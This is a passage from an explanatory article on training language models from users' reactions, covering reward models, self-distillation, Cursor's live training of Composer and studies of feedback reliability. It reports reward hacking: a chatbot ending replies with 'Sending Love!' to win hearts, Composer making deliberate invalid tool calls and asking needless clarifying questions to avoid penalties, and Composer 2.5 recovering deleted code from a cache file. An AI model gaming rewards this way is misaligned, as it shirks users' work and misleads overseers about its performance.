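where *y* is now the label, *x* is everything the model is given, and $\mathbb{I}(y>k)$ is 1 if the label is above *k* and 0 if it isn't. For her label of 2, the loss rewards a high probability that the level is above 1 and low probabilities that it is above 2 or 3. The score for a new answer is the expected level:

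$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y>k \mid x)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the answer scores 2.5.

The 8-billion-weight version scored 69.7% on a set of hard comparisons that tests whether a reward model picks the factual answer over a better-styled wrong one. A conventional reward model with 70 billion weights scored 54.0%. On RewardBench, a more general test, the larger model scored 95.1% and the smaller one 86.0%.

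A small group of labels had a surprisingly large effect. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues corrected the labels for about 572 such complaints. The correction raised the smaller reward model's rate of preferring the proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4% of test cases, but lowered its accuracy in preferring helpful answers when requests were harmless from 97.0% to 72.0%.

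#### From scores to a new model

Full reinforcement learning would use these scores as the reward, with the KL penalty to limit drift. Peng and colleagues judged that this would take too much compute and be too unstable, so they used an online form of DPO. During training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight answers to each of about 20,000 prompts, and the best- and worst-scoring answers to each prompt formed a preference pair. The model's average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model scored the answers.

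Jin and colleagues had the model write 64 candidate answers to each request and had an existing reward model score them given the user's persona. This raised the AlpacaEval score from 20.9 to 77.9. A reward model without access to the persona raised it to 77.0, so nearly all of the gain came from the general reward model rather than from knowledge of the users.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the method on the live Meta AI chatbot. They measured satisfaction by the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. They built a training set of 1 million replies, increased the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict the probability that a reply would receive a heart.

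The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and heart reactions from users. At each step the model wrote four candidate answers and learned from the one selected. The helpfulness and safety rewards had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 throughout. In a test with live users, a weight of 0.1 on hearts increased the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 increased it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the replies became noticeably more cheerful. Under strong optimization for hearts, the model also learned to end with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", a clear case of reward hacking. Scientists might press a heart for different reasons, but a research model trained on their reactions could also learn to sound agreeable instead of checking whether a citation supports the claim.

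A newer approach uses the logs to train simulated users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes models based on Google's Gemma 3 that learned from real conversations to generate a user's next message, along with private thoughts about the assistant's reply and a numerical rating. The rating is then used as the reward for training an assistant. The simulators' ratings correlated more strongly with real users' ratings than those of a model that was only prompted to act as a user. A simulator trained on a research tool's logs could produce any number of objections like the biologist's without her taking part, though it would still have to distinguish justified objections from unjustified ones.

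### Learning from the user's next message

The reward model reduces the biologist's objection to a number. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead use the whole message, and they need no labeller, reward model or rewritten answer. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), relies on the fact that a language model can often fix its answer after reading an objection. It uses the model that has read the objection as a teacher for the same model without the objection.

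One update needs the conversation up to the answer *x*, the answer *y* and the user's next message *o*. The training program first computes the probability that the model gives to each token of its answer in the ordinary way, from *x* and the earlier tokens. It then adds the user's message to the prompt, with a note that this is a future message which should guide the answer, and computes the probabilities of the same tokens again. The model doesn't write a new answer at this stage. Each token gets an "advantage", the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

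$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the token's probability without the user's message, $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$, and $q_i$ is its probability with that message, $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})$.

In the sentence "One study shows that bacteria survive ampicillin by going dormant", the model might give "bacteria" a probability of 0.40 without the objection (the probabilities here are invented). Adding the objection that the paper tested only one strain of *E. coli* to the prompt lowers this to 0.10, so the token's advantage is log(0.10/0.40), or about −1.39. The probability of the opening word "One" rises from 0.20 to 0.50, because a claim about a single study now fits better than one about studies in general. Its advantage is log(0.50/0.20), or about +0.92.

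The program then changes the weights in proportion to

$$\sum_i A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Moving the weights along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ makes a token more likely. A positive advantage moves them in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. After a negative update, the model is less likely to write "bacteria" at that point, even though the prompt contains no objection. The program holds the advantages fixed during the update, so the model can't reduce the loss by changing how it processes the user's message.

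Only words in the original answer get advantages, so the phrase "a laboratory strain of *E. coli*", which isn't in that answer, gets none. When "bacteria" loses probability, other words gain it, but not necessarily the right ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an equivalent version that compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which would credit the right words directly, but they used the simpler version in their experiments.

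An irrelevant follow-up should produce almost no change. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for an email to a colleague and then asks "What is 27\*4?" The advantages stay close to zero because the new question gives little information about how to write the email. If the user asks for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative advantages.

The researchers also give a theoretical reason to expect this to work. If users choose their next message roughly according to how well it serves their aims, and the model uses that message as a perfect statistician would use new evidence, then the average advantage of a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward for it, minus a normalising term. They call these assumptions idealised. Even if the assumptions held, the method would learn what the user wants, which may differ from what is true. If the biologist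 were wrong about the paper and the model accepted her objection anyway, training would make the correct sentence less likely.

#### The experiment on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues removed about 6,000 conversations that had no follow-up message from the roughly 20,000 in WildFeedback. The remaining 14,000 gave about 50,000 interactions, each with a context, an answer and a next message. They trained four models, two from Alibaba's Qwen3 series and two versions of Ai2's Olmo 3, and tested each before and after training.

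| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval (following instructions) | Arena-Hard v2 (hard prompts) | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B (SFT) | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B (DPO) | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

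Qwen3-8B improved on every test, but most of the gains were small. Its 2.6-point gain on AlpacaEval is only suggestive, because a simple win rate near 50% on 805 requests has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but got worse on the hard prompts, which are mostly mathematics and coding. The researchers suspect that smaller models are less able to interpret what users' messages imply about the models' answers. If so, a developer with a stronger model could get more from the same logs.

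They repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B with 14,000 random WildChat conversations, not selected for feedback. The AlpacaEval score still rose, to 50.7, but the score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4 and MMLU-Pro from 62.5 to 62.4. Training on unselected logs did little harm but helped less than training on logs selected for feedback.

SDPO adapts to one person much faster. In a test with simulated users, Qwen3-4B learned a preference for concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries. After 50 interactions, its summaries beat the untrained model's in more than 85% of comparisons, and after 200, in more than 95%. When the simulated user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. The judge model was instructed to ignore factual correctness, so the test measured how quickly Qwen3-4B picked up a style. Learning from a scientist's correction to the scope of a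 citation is harder, because the model has to work out when the same correction applies to another paper.

### When a different model wrote the answers

All four methods work less well when the logged answers come from a model other than the one in training. If an old model wrote "bacteria" and the new one would almost never write it at that point, making the word still less likely achieves nothing. The standard statistical correction is to weight each logged answer by the probability that the new model would write it, divided by the probability that the old model gave it. If the old model wrote a sentence with a probability of 0.20 and the new one would write it with a probability of 0.02, the sentence gets a weight of 0.1. WildChat, whose replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, does not include the old models' probabilities, so Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on the logged answers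 without the correction and accepted that their objective was biased. They also tried to estimate the missing probabilities by training a model to imitate the logged answers, but this made little difference to the results.

A company that trains its own model can save these probabilities when it serves each answer. An operator that buys answers from another provider may have only the text. It can still train another model on the text, as far as its contract allows, but it has less information to correct for the difference between the model that wrote the answers and the one being trained.

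Developers can also regenerate the answers. For a second version of WildFeedback, Shi and colleagues had the model in training write both answers, the preferred one with a summary of the user's wishes and the rejected one without it. These smaller models followed the wishes less reliably than GPT-4 did, so the researchers discarded many pairs. Qwen 2 scored higher on AlpacaEval with its own answers (42.6) than with GPT-4's (39.4), while Phi 3 and Llama 3 did better with GPT-4's. A model learns more easily from answers in its own distribution, but a stronger model's answers may be good enough to make up for the mismatch.

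Rewriting the answers also weakens their link to the user's reaction. Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies with Llama's but kept the users' original follow-ups. If a user had objected to ChatGPT's overly broad claim about all bacteria, and Llama's reply correctly limited the claim to *E. coli*, the objection would now follow an answer without that error. Their quality filter can remove some of these cases because it discards a revision that scores worse than the reply before it.

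A reward model can be a better way to use old logs, because it learns from the old answers but scores new ones. Peng and colleagues tested how much fresh answers matter. Llama's average score rose only from 58.1 to 58.6 when they collected its answers before training and used the same pairs throughout, but it reached 62.6 when Llama wrote new answers during training. They attribute the difference mainly to the model changing during training while the pairs stayed the same, though part of it may come from the number of answers per prompt, which was four in the first case and eight in the second. A reward model still learns from reactions to older answers, so it may score new kinds of mistakes badly. Updating the model quickly, as Cursor does, is one way to limit this problem.

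## Training on live users: the case of Cursor's coding agent

Cursor has described retraining a model several times a day on its users' reactions. The case is relevant to research tools because researchers also write analysis code in such editors, and because Cursor ran into practical problems that don't arise in experiments on old chat logs. But a coding editor can't represent a literature tool, whose mistakes may take months to be noticed. Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November 2026, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

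### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor first used the approach on Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion and ignores it otherwise. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, puts the volume at over 400 million requests a day and gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

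$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when *p*, its chance of acceptance, is above 0.25, so training pushes the model to make suggestions only above that threshold. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code.

The update then follows the gradient of the average reward *J*:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

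Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is what the model did, and *R* is the reward, which plays the same role as the advantage in SDPO. The formula holds only for on-policy data, so Cursor has to release each new version and collect users' reactions to it before the next update. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the reactions took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes at the same volume of requests, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all of the higher acceptance rate came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. Programmers probably welcome that, but it doesn't show that the model got better at writing code.

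### The five-hour loop

In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor had extended live training to Composer, its agent model, which carries out whole requests over many steps. Cursor releases a checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) to people who use Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. The editor records how they respond. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, turns the responses into rewards and uses them to update all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint for significant regressions on its evaluations, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and repeats the cycle, which takes about five hours.

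Cursor trains on live users because users are hard to simulate. Composer gets most of its practice in artificial coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues say it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it. A model that plays the user would introduce its own errors. Simulations have another problem, according to Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he says the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake, and then tries tricks to get a better reward there.

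Live reactions are much noisier than simulated scores, though. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the infrastructure, explained in the same interview that the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times in a simulation. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, each success scores 0.25 above the group's average of 0.75 and each failure scores 0.75 below it, which corrects for the task's difficulty. A live request gets only one attempt and one reaction, so if the user complains, the code may have been bad or the request may have been impossible.

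Cursor needs large batches because it can only average this noise away over many requests. If half of all reactions are favourable, the average of 100 reactions has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With 10,000 reactions, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, and a one-point improvement in the share of favourable reactions just becomes detectable.

Waiting for a large batch from a single version of the model leaves expensive processors idle, and Cassano called the method "pretty inefficient". Failed attempts waste customers' time as well as computing power. Dzhulgakov called live training the "cherry on top", and Cursor can't use it to build a model from scratch because people have to want to use a model before they'll give it any feedback.

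### What the A/B test measured

Jackson and colleagues report results from A/B testing, in which different users get different versions of a product. With live training, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%.

Cursor measured its own product and did not publish the number of users, the starting rates or the margins of error. It also did not say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If Composer's edits had started at the 59% survival rate that Baumann and colleagues found for agents' code, a relative change would bring the rate to 60.3% and a percentage-point change would bring it to 61.3%.

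The measures of edits and follow-ups are also close to what Cursor trained the model on, because the reward is based on users' responses and partly on the agent's edits. The results therefore suggest that training improved what it rewarded, but they don't show that the code was more often correct. An edit can survive because nobody checked it, and a user who gives up sends no follow-up. An agent can also raise the share of its edits that survive by attempting fewer difficult ones, and the A/B figures don't include how many edits it made. The test didn't measure general capabilities outside coding.

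### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer did in fact learn to avoid difficult work, in two ways that Jackson and colleagues describe as reward hacking.

Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of succeeding. A real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call avoids any penalty because the example is discarded. Discarding the example doesn't directly reinforce the invalid call. But each penalised failure makes a real attempt less likely on that kind of task, so other responses become more likely, including invalid calls, which are never penalised. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

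The other hack was harder to spot, because asking a clarifying question is often right, such as when a request is ambiguous. Composer began to ask questions in place of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a fix the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but it hasn't published the new formula.

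Tab's simplified reward has the same feature by design. Doing nothing earns zero, which is sensible when the programmer hasn't asked for anything. But a Composer user has asked for something, so the model shouldn't be able to avoid the task without penalty. A literature tool with a similar reward might learn to keep asking a biologist which bacteria she means, or to qualify every claim so heavily that she has nothing to correct.

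Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users want their work done and will react. This is plausible for failures that users can see. But users' reactions, as the reward then counted them, did not stop the problem with clarifying questions. Cursor found it by watching the editing rate. Errors that users like or never discover would be even harder to catch.

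### How much of Composer came from live use

Composer 2 is based on Kimi K2.5, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot confirmed this in a statement that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them for each token.

According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining on a large body of data, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on simulated sessions that imitate the real editor as closely as possible, down to a shadow copy of Cursor's own servers. Besides correctness, the rewards covered coding style and communication, with penalties for faults such as unfinished to-do lists. The report gives these scores, all from Cursor's own test setup:

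| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Moonshot itself reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of bug-fixing tasks, so the size of the gain on that test depends heavily on the setup. The gain on CursorBench is much larger. Cursor credits the overall improvement over Kimi to continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, and says the reinforcement learning ran on simulated tasks.

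Cursor hasn't published how it divides training between simulated and live work. Cassano confirmed that it was also training on live users at the time, but he described their role as late and limited, saying that simulation teaches the model to reason and call tools before users see it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also emphasizes simulation. The company kept Kimi as the base and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it until the program's tests pass. Composer 2.5 found ways to cheat here too, in one case by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

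Composer 2.5 also learned from written hints. The method is close to SDPO, but the extra text comes from the training system rather than from the user. For example, if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, the system inserts a list of the available tools at that point. This helps with long sessions, where a single reward at the end gives very little information about which of several hundred steps went wrong.

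Even the simulated training depends partly on users. In a conference talk, *Recursive Model Improvement*, Robinson (2026) explained that Cursor sorts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and written comments by the weakness they reveal. Cursor uses this feedback, along with A/B tests, to choose evaluations and harder training tasks. A user's complaint can therefore affect a later model even if Cursor never uses that session as a reward. The continued pretraining may also have drawn on usage. When the interviewer suggested that having so much coding data made training on that scale possible, Cassano agreed, but he didn't say how much of the data came from customers.

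### From a coding specialist to a general model

Cursor designed Composer to specialize in software engineering inside its own editor. Cassano compared a model's weights to a storage drive with limited space, and said Cursor wanted to use all of it for that work. In the independent tests cited in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 scored 63 on a coding index, against 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. The approach kept costs down, with a task costing $0.44 on average with Composer's fast version and $4.14 with Opus.

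Cursor's data was also used to train a more general model, Grok 4.5, which Cursor and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) developed jointly and released in July 2026. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering a wide range of users' interactions with codebases and software tools. Cursor calls Grok 4.5 the first model it has built for more than software engineering. It chose broader training data than for Composer 2.5, including science and mathematics tasks, research papers and other knowledge work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company was pitching Grok 4.5 more for coding and agentic work than as a consumer chatbot, but Cursor also lists data science, finance and legal work among its uses.

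This is direct evidence that usage data from a narrow tool went into a much broader model. Cursor published no comparison with a version trained without the data, so it is unknown how much the data helped. Cursor also did not separate users' sessions from ordinary code in the total. The reinforcement learning it describes for Grok 4.5 used constructed problems, so the logs apparently served as training material, without a live loop like Composer's.

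CursorBench results can't settle the question either. Cursor disclosed that Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an unfair advantage on the benchmark. The company has removed the snapshot for future models.

What a model learns from users can also reach later models that aren't trained on the usage logs. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes how Grok 4.5 wrote new example trajectories for Grok 4.6 in science, software engineering and knowledge work, and how other models filtered out the bad ones. Anything Grok 4.5 had learned from customers' sessions could have shaped those examples.

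### What would change for research work

An operator of a research tool could copy much of this. Cursor began with another company's open model, and Cassano recommends training to any company that generates a lot of AI output and has a product to optimise. Some operators, like Elicit, have ruled out this kind of training for their enterprise customers.

A smaller operator would struggle to fill the batches. The Asta dataset contains 258,935 queries collected over about seven months, or roughly 250 every five hours. Tab takes about a minute to handle as many requests as the whole dataset contains, although each one is far simpler than a research question. At Asta's pace, collecting 10,000 reactions would take about eight days if every query produced a usable one. It would take more than a year if the only reactions were thumbs ratings, which users gave on fewer than 2% of reports.

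Delay is a bigger obstacle. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work. Cassano expects to lengthen the training cycle to match. The biologist's objection about *E. coli* would still arrive in time, since she raises it minutes after reading the report. But if a reviewer finds six months later that a paper was misread in her manuscript, an operator releasing a checkpoint every five hours would by then have released more than 850 newer versions.

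The usual weighting for old data becomes unreliable over a long report because the probability ratios for individual tokens multiply. If the new model gives each of 1,000 tokens 99% of its old probability, the report's weight is about 0.00004, and the reviewer's finding has almost no effect on training. If the new model gives each token 101% of its old probability, the weight is about 21,000, and that one report could outweigh the rest of the batch.

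A model trained in a fast loop would therefore learn mostly from what scientists notice straight away, such as whether a report is readable and its citations look relevant. Analysis code has the same problem in a milder form. A script with the wrong statistical test may run without errors and stay in the project for years, and a reward for code that stays in place would count it as a success.

The slower process that Robinson describes seems to suit late discoveries better. The operator could turn the reviewer's finding into a test question, with the misread paper attached and a note of what it showed. Every new version of the model could then attempt the question, whichever version had made the original mistake. An expert would have to write the note and check that the reviewer was right, which Cursor's automatic loop doesn't require.

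## How reliable users' reactions are as a training signal

Developers can predict users' reactions fairly well, but a reward model that does so can still be a poor guide to what a chatbot should do. Han and colleagues compared their reward model's scores for ten versions of Meta's chat model with the results of live tests, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions. The same reward model sometimes penalised proper refusals, because users seldom put a heart on a refusal. Reactions to a research tool are a good training signal only if scientists tend to approve of true answers and object to false ones.

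### The dispute over complaints

Researchers disagree about whether even a clear complaint helps to improve a model. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether complaints show which requests a model handles badly, and whether the content of a complaint shows what a better answer looks like. They used WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a website where people compare models.

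They used GPT-4o-mini to find the complaints and to write new answers to the users' requests. It answered one set of randomly chosen requests from scratch. It also answered requests that had drawn a complaint, once from scratch and once with the old answer and the complaint in view. Liu and colleagues then trained two older models with 7 billion weights, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate 20,000 answers of each kind. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, whose real user requests are more than five times as long on average. These are the results for WildChat:

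| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests with complaints, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests with complaints, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the content of users' complaints helped both models on the short questions and hurt both on the long ones. Mistral still did far better than before training, but only because it was imitating a stronger model. It would have gained much more from answers that ignored the complaints. The LMSYS results were similar, except that using the content made no difference to Mistral on the short questions.

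Liu and colleagues suggest that models that have learned to guess at unspoken wishes follow WildBench requests less closely because those requests already spell out what the user wants. During training, the models saw the request and an answer that took the user's complaint into account, but not the complaint itself. If a biologist had complained that she wanted only papers since 2020, a model trained this way could learn to leave out older papers for people who need them.

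Praise was an even worse guide. On average, the requests before praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and in the LMSYS data many came from people who praised a model after getting it to break its rules. The researchers also tried a method that simply promotes answers that drew praise and suppresses those that drew complaints. It helped Mistral on the short questions but lowered Vicuna's WildBench score with both datasets.

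Some of the trouble may have come from poor detection of feedback. In conversations where the researchers had labelled every turn, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback. The human labellers agreed with each other much more closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 when sorting messages into praise, complaint or neither.

#### The reply

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback works but automatic judges fail to detect that it does. To test this, they took o3's answers to 500 hard requests, mostly in programming, mathematics and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant one error at a time. It reversed a cause and its effect, deleted an essential detail, replaced a name or number with a wrong one, or reversed a logical condition. It also wrote a short complaint,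 in the style of a hurried user, explaining how to fix the error.

A large model (Gemini 3 Flash again) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised the faulty answers, with and without the complaint. A stronger Gemini model checked whether each revision had dealt with the problem. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints from open collections of conversations.

| Revisions that dealt with the problem | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
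|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |

The stronger Gemini model also compared the two revisions directly, without seeing the complaint. On real conversations, it preferred the large model's uninformed revision in 55.4% of cases and the informed one in 32.5%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at the cases where only the informed revision had dealt with the complaint. Gemini still chose that revision in just 34% of these cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

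The paper gives two explanations. Without a complaint to work from, a model tends to polish an answer's style, and the judge favors polished answers. Judges also tend to miss errors that a model of similar ability couldn't have fixed on its own. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed a planted error, the judge picked the corrected answer in 81% of cases for the small model but in only 55% for the large one, which is closer to the judge in ability.

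The evidence from planted errors is fairly strong, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. They checked 64 of the corrupted answers by hand and found that 92% were wrong. The automatic check of the revisions agreed with manual labels with a kappa of 0.81.

On real conversations, the same comparison gave a kappa of only 0.24, from 63 samples, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may really be mistakes in deciding which revision had dealt with the complaint. To count as dealing with it, a revision only had to do what the user asked, whether or not the user was right, and a model that has read the complaint has an obvious advantage at that. A model had also filtered the real data beforehand to remove complaints that reflected one person's taste or circumstances, and 47.9% of the complaints remained.

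Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment also involved no training. The models revised single answers, and the researchers expect the benefit to carry over to changes in a model's weights but did not test this. Liu and colleagues did train models, and a judge's bias explains their results only in part. In one test, they showed the complaint to the reward model that compared the answers, and it still preferred the informed answer in just 48% of LMSYS cases and 44% of WildChat cases. GPT-4 also gave complaint-trained models higher marks on MT-Bench in most comparisons, so it can't have been biased against them everywhere. A judge that fails mainly on hard questions would fit both results, but nobody has shown that this happened on WildBench. Tests with fixed answers, which need no judge model, would help settle this.

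### What a reader can check

Every complaint about a planted error was correct, but in research the bigger problem is often that nobody complains. The biologist objected to the claim about *E. coli* because she opened the paper and knew what to look for. If she asks about a neighbouring field, an unfaithful summary looks much like a faithful one, since both are fluent and include a citation. She would have to read the paper to tell them apart, which is the work she hoped the tool would save her. A mathematician with a ten-page proof has the same difficulty, because a false step may take days to find and doesn't make the proof read any less smoothly.

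People also ask these tools questions whose answers they can't judge well. About half of the queries to Asta's report-writing tool were broad explorations of a topic, and those users presumably knew less about the topic than the report covered.

Checking an answer takes effort even when it is possible. In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), a study of AI answer engines that cite their sources, 14 of 21 participants complained about the extra work of verifying answers. One said that five paragraphs with 300 sources would be no help, because each source would have to be checked.

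Users seem to reward citations without checking them. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's choices between answers from AI models with web search and found that they preferred answers with more citations. Citations that didn't support the claim raised preference about as much as citations that did (the coefficients were 0.27 and 0.29), while citations that contradicted it had no significant effect. Of the available evidence, this comes closest to the case of a literature tool. A model trained on such choices would learn to add citations whether or not they support the claim.

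### How many approved answers are right

Suppose users approve 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones (the numbers are invented). If 60 of every 100 answers to easy questions are right, users approve 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so 77% of the approved answers are right. If only 30 of every 100 answers to hard questions are right, users approve 27 right answers and 28 wrong ones, so 49% of the approved answers are right.

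In general, if a share *p* of answers is right, and users approve right answers at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

The users in the example judge answers equally well on both kinds of question. The approved answers are worse on the harder kind only because more of the answers are wrong to begin with. On real research questions, *b* would probably rise as well, since answers to harder questions are also harder to check.

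Approval still carries some information, since 49% of the approved answers to the hard questions were right, compared with 30% of all answers to them. But a developer who trained a model to imitate the approved answers would be teaching it slightly more wrong answers than right ones. Collecting more reactions, as Cursor does with its large batches, would average out random noise but wouldn't raise the share of approved answers that are right.

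In this example, users' disapproval is more reliable than their approval. On the easy questions, they disapprove of 6 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 80% of the answers they disapprove of are wrong. On the hard questions, 93% are. A developer with limited trust in users could therefore train only on their disapproval, though disapproval alone doesn't reveal the right answer.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because the model can raise its approval rate without being right more often. On the hard questions, users approve 55% of answers. If the model learned to write more convincingly, so that users approved 60% of its wrong answers instead of 40%, total approval would rise to 69%. To get the same increase through accuracy alone, the model would have to raise its share of right answers from 30% to 58%. Both changes earn the same reward, and writing more convincingly may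 well be easier to learn.

### Thanks for work that failed

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied what happens when a model learns from its users' reactions each night. The study covers 127 simulated runs of up to a year, with small versions of Qwen3 (0.6 or 1.7 billion weights). In each run, the model worked through 30 tasks a day and trained at night on the attempts that were accepted. Depending on the run, acceptance was based on the task's true result, the model's own opinion, or the judgment of a separate model that read the user's reaction and never changed.

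Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the simulated user knew whether the purchase was right. When the model was judged by the true result, its score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged itself, it improved for about a week and then got worse. In five runs that each lasted a year, where it also saw the user's words, its average final score was 5.

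Reading the user's reaction worked only as long as the reader could recognise politeness. In one run a shopper asked for loafers, the model bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. An early version of the reader scored this as full approval. Three of the five runs with that version collapsed after learning from such thanks on the first night. A later version first checked whether the reaction was a verdict on the result. In a test on recorded reactions, this cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints read as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of its five runs stayed close to the true-result runs for two weeks, then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Kongsilp doesn't know why, since few of their lessons were failures.

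The second benchmark, τ²-bench, is closer to the situation of a scientist who can't check a summary. The model works as a customer-service agent, and whether it has completed a task depends on a database that the customer can't see. The later version of the reader interpreted the customers correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. One customer had asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer replied "C'est parfait", and the reader accepted the conversation as a lesson.

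Users' thanks were more misleading on some tasks than on others. Before any learning, the reader detected clear approval after 50% of completed retail tasks and 6% of failed ones, but after 6% of completed airline tasks and 30% of failed ones. For the airline tasks, *b* is therefore larger than *a* in the formula above, so an approved answer is less likely to be right than an average one. This may be because some airline tasks require the agent to refuse the customer's request, and customers seldom like being refused.

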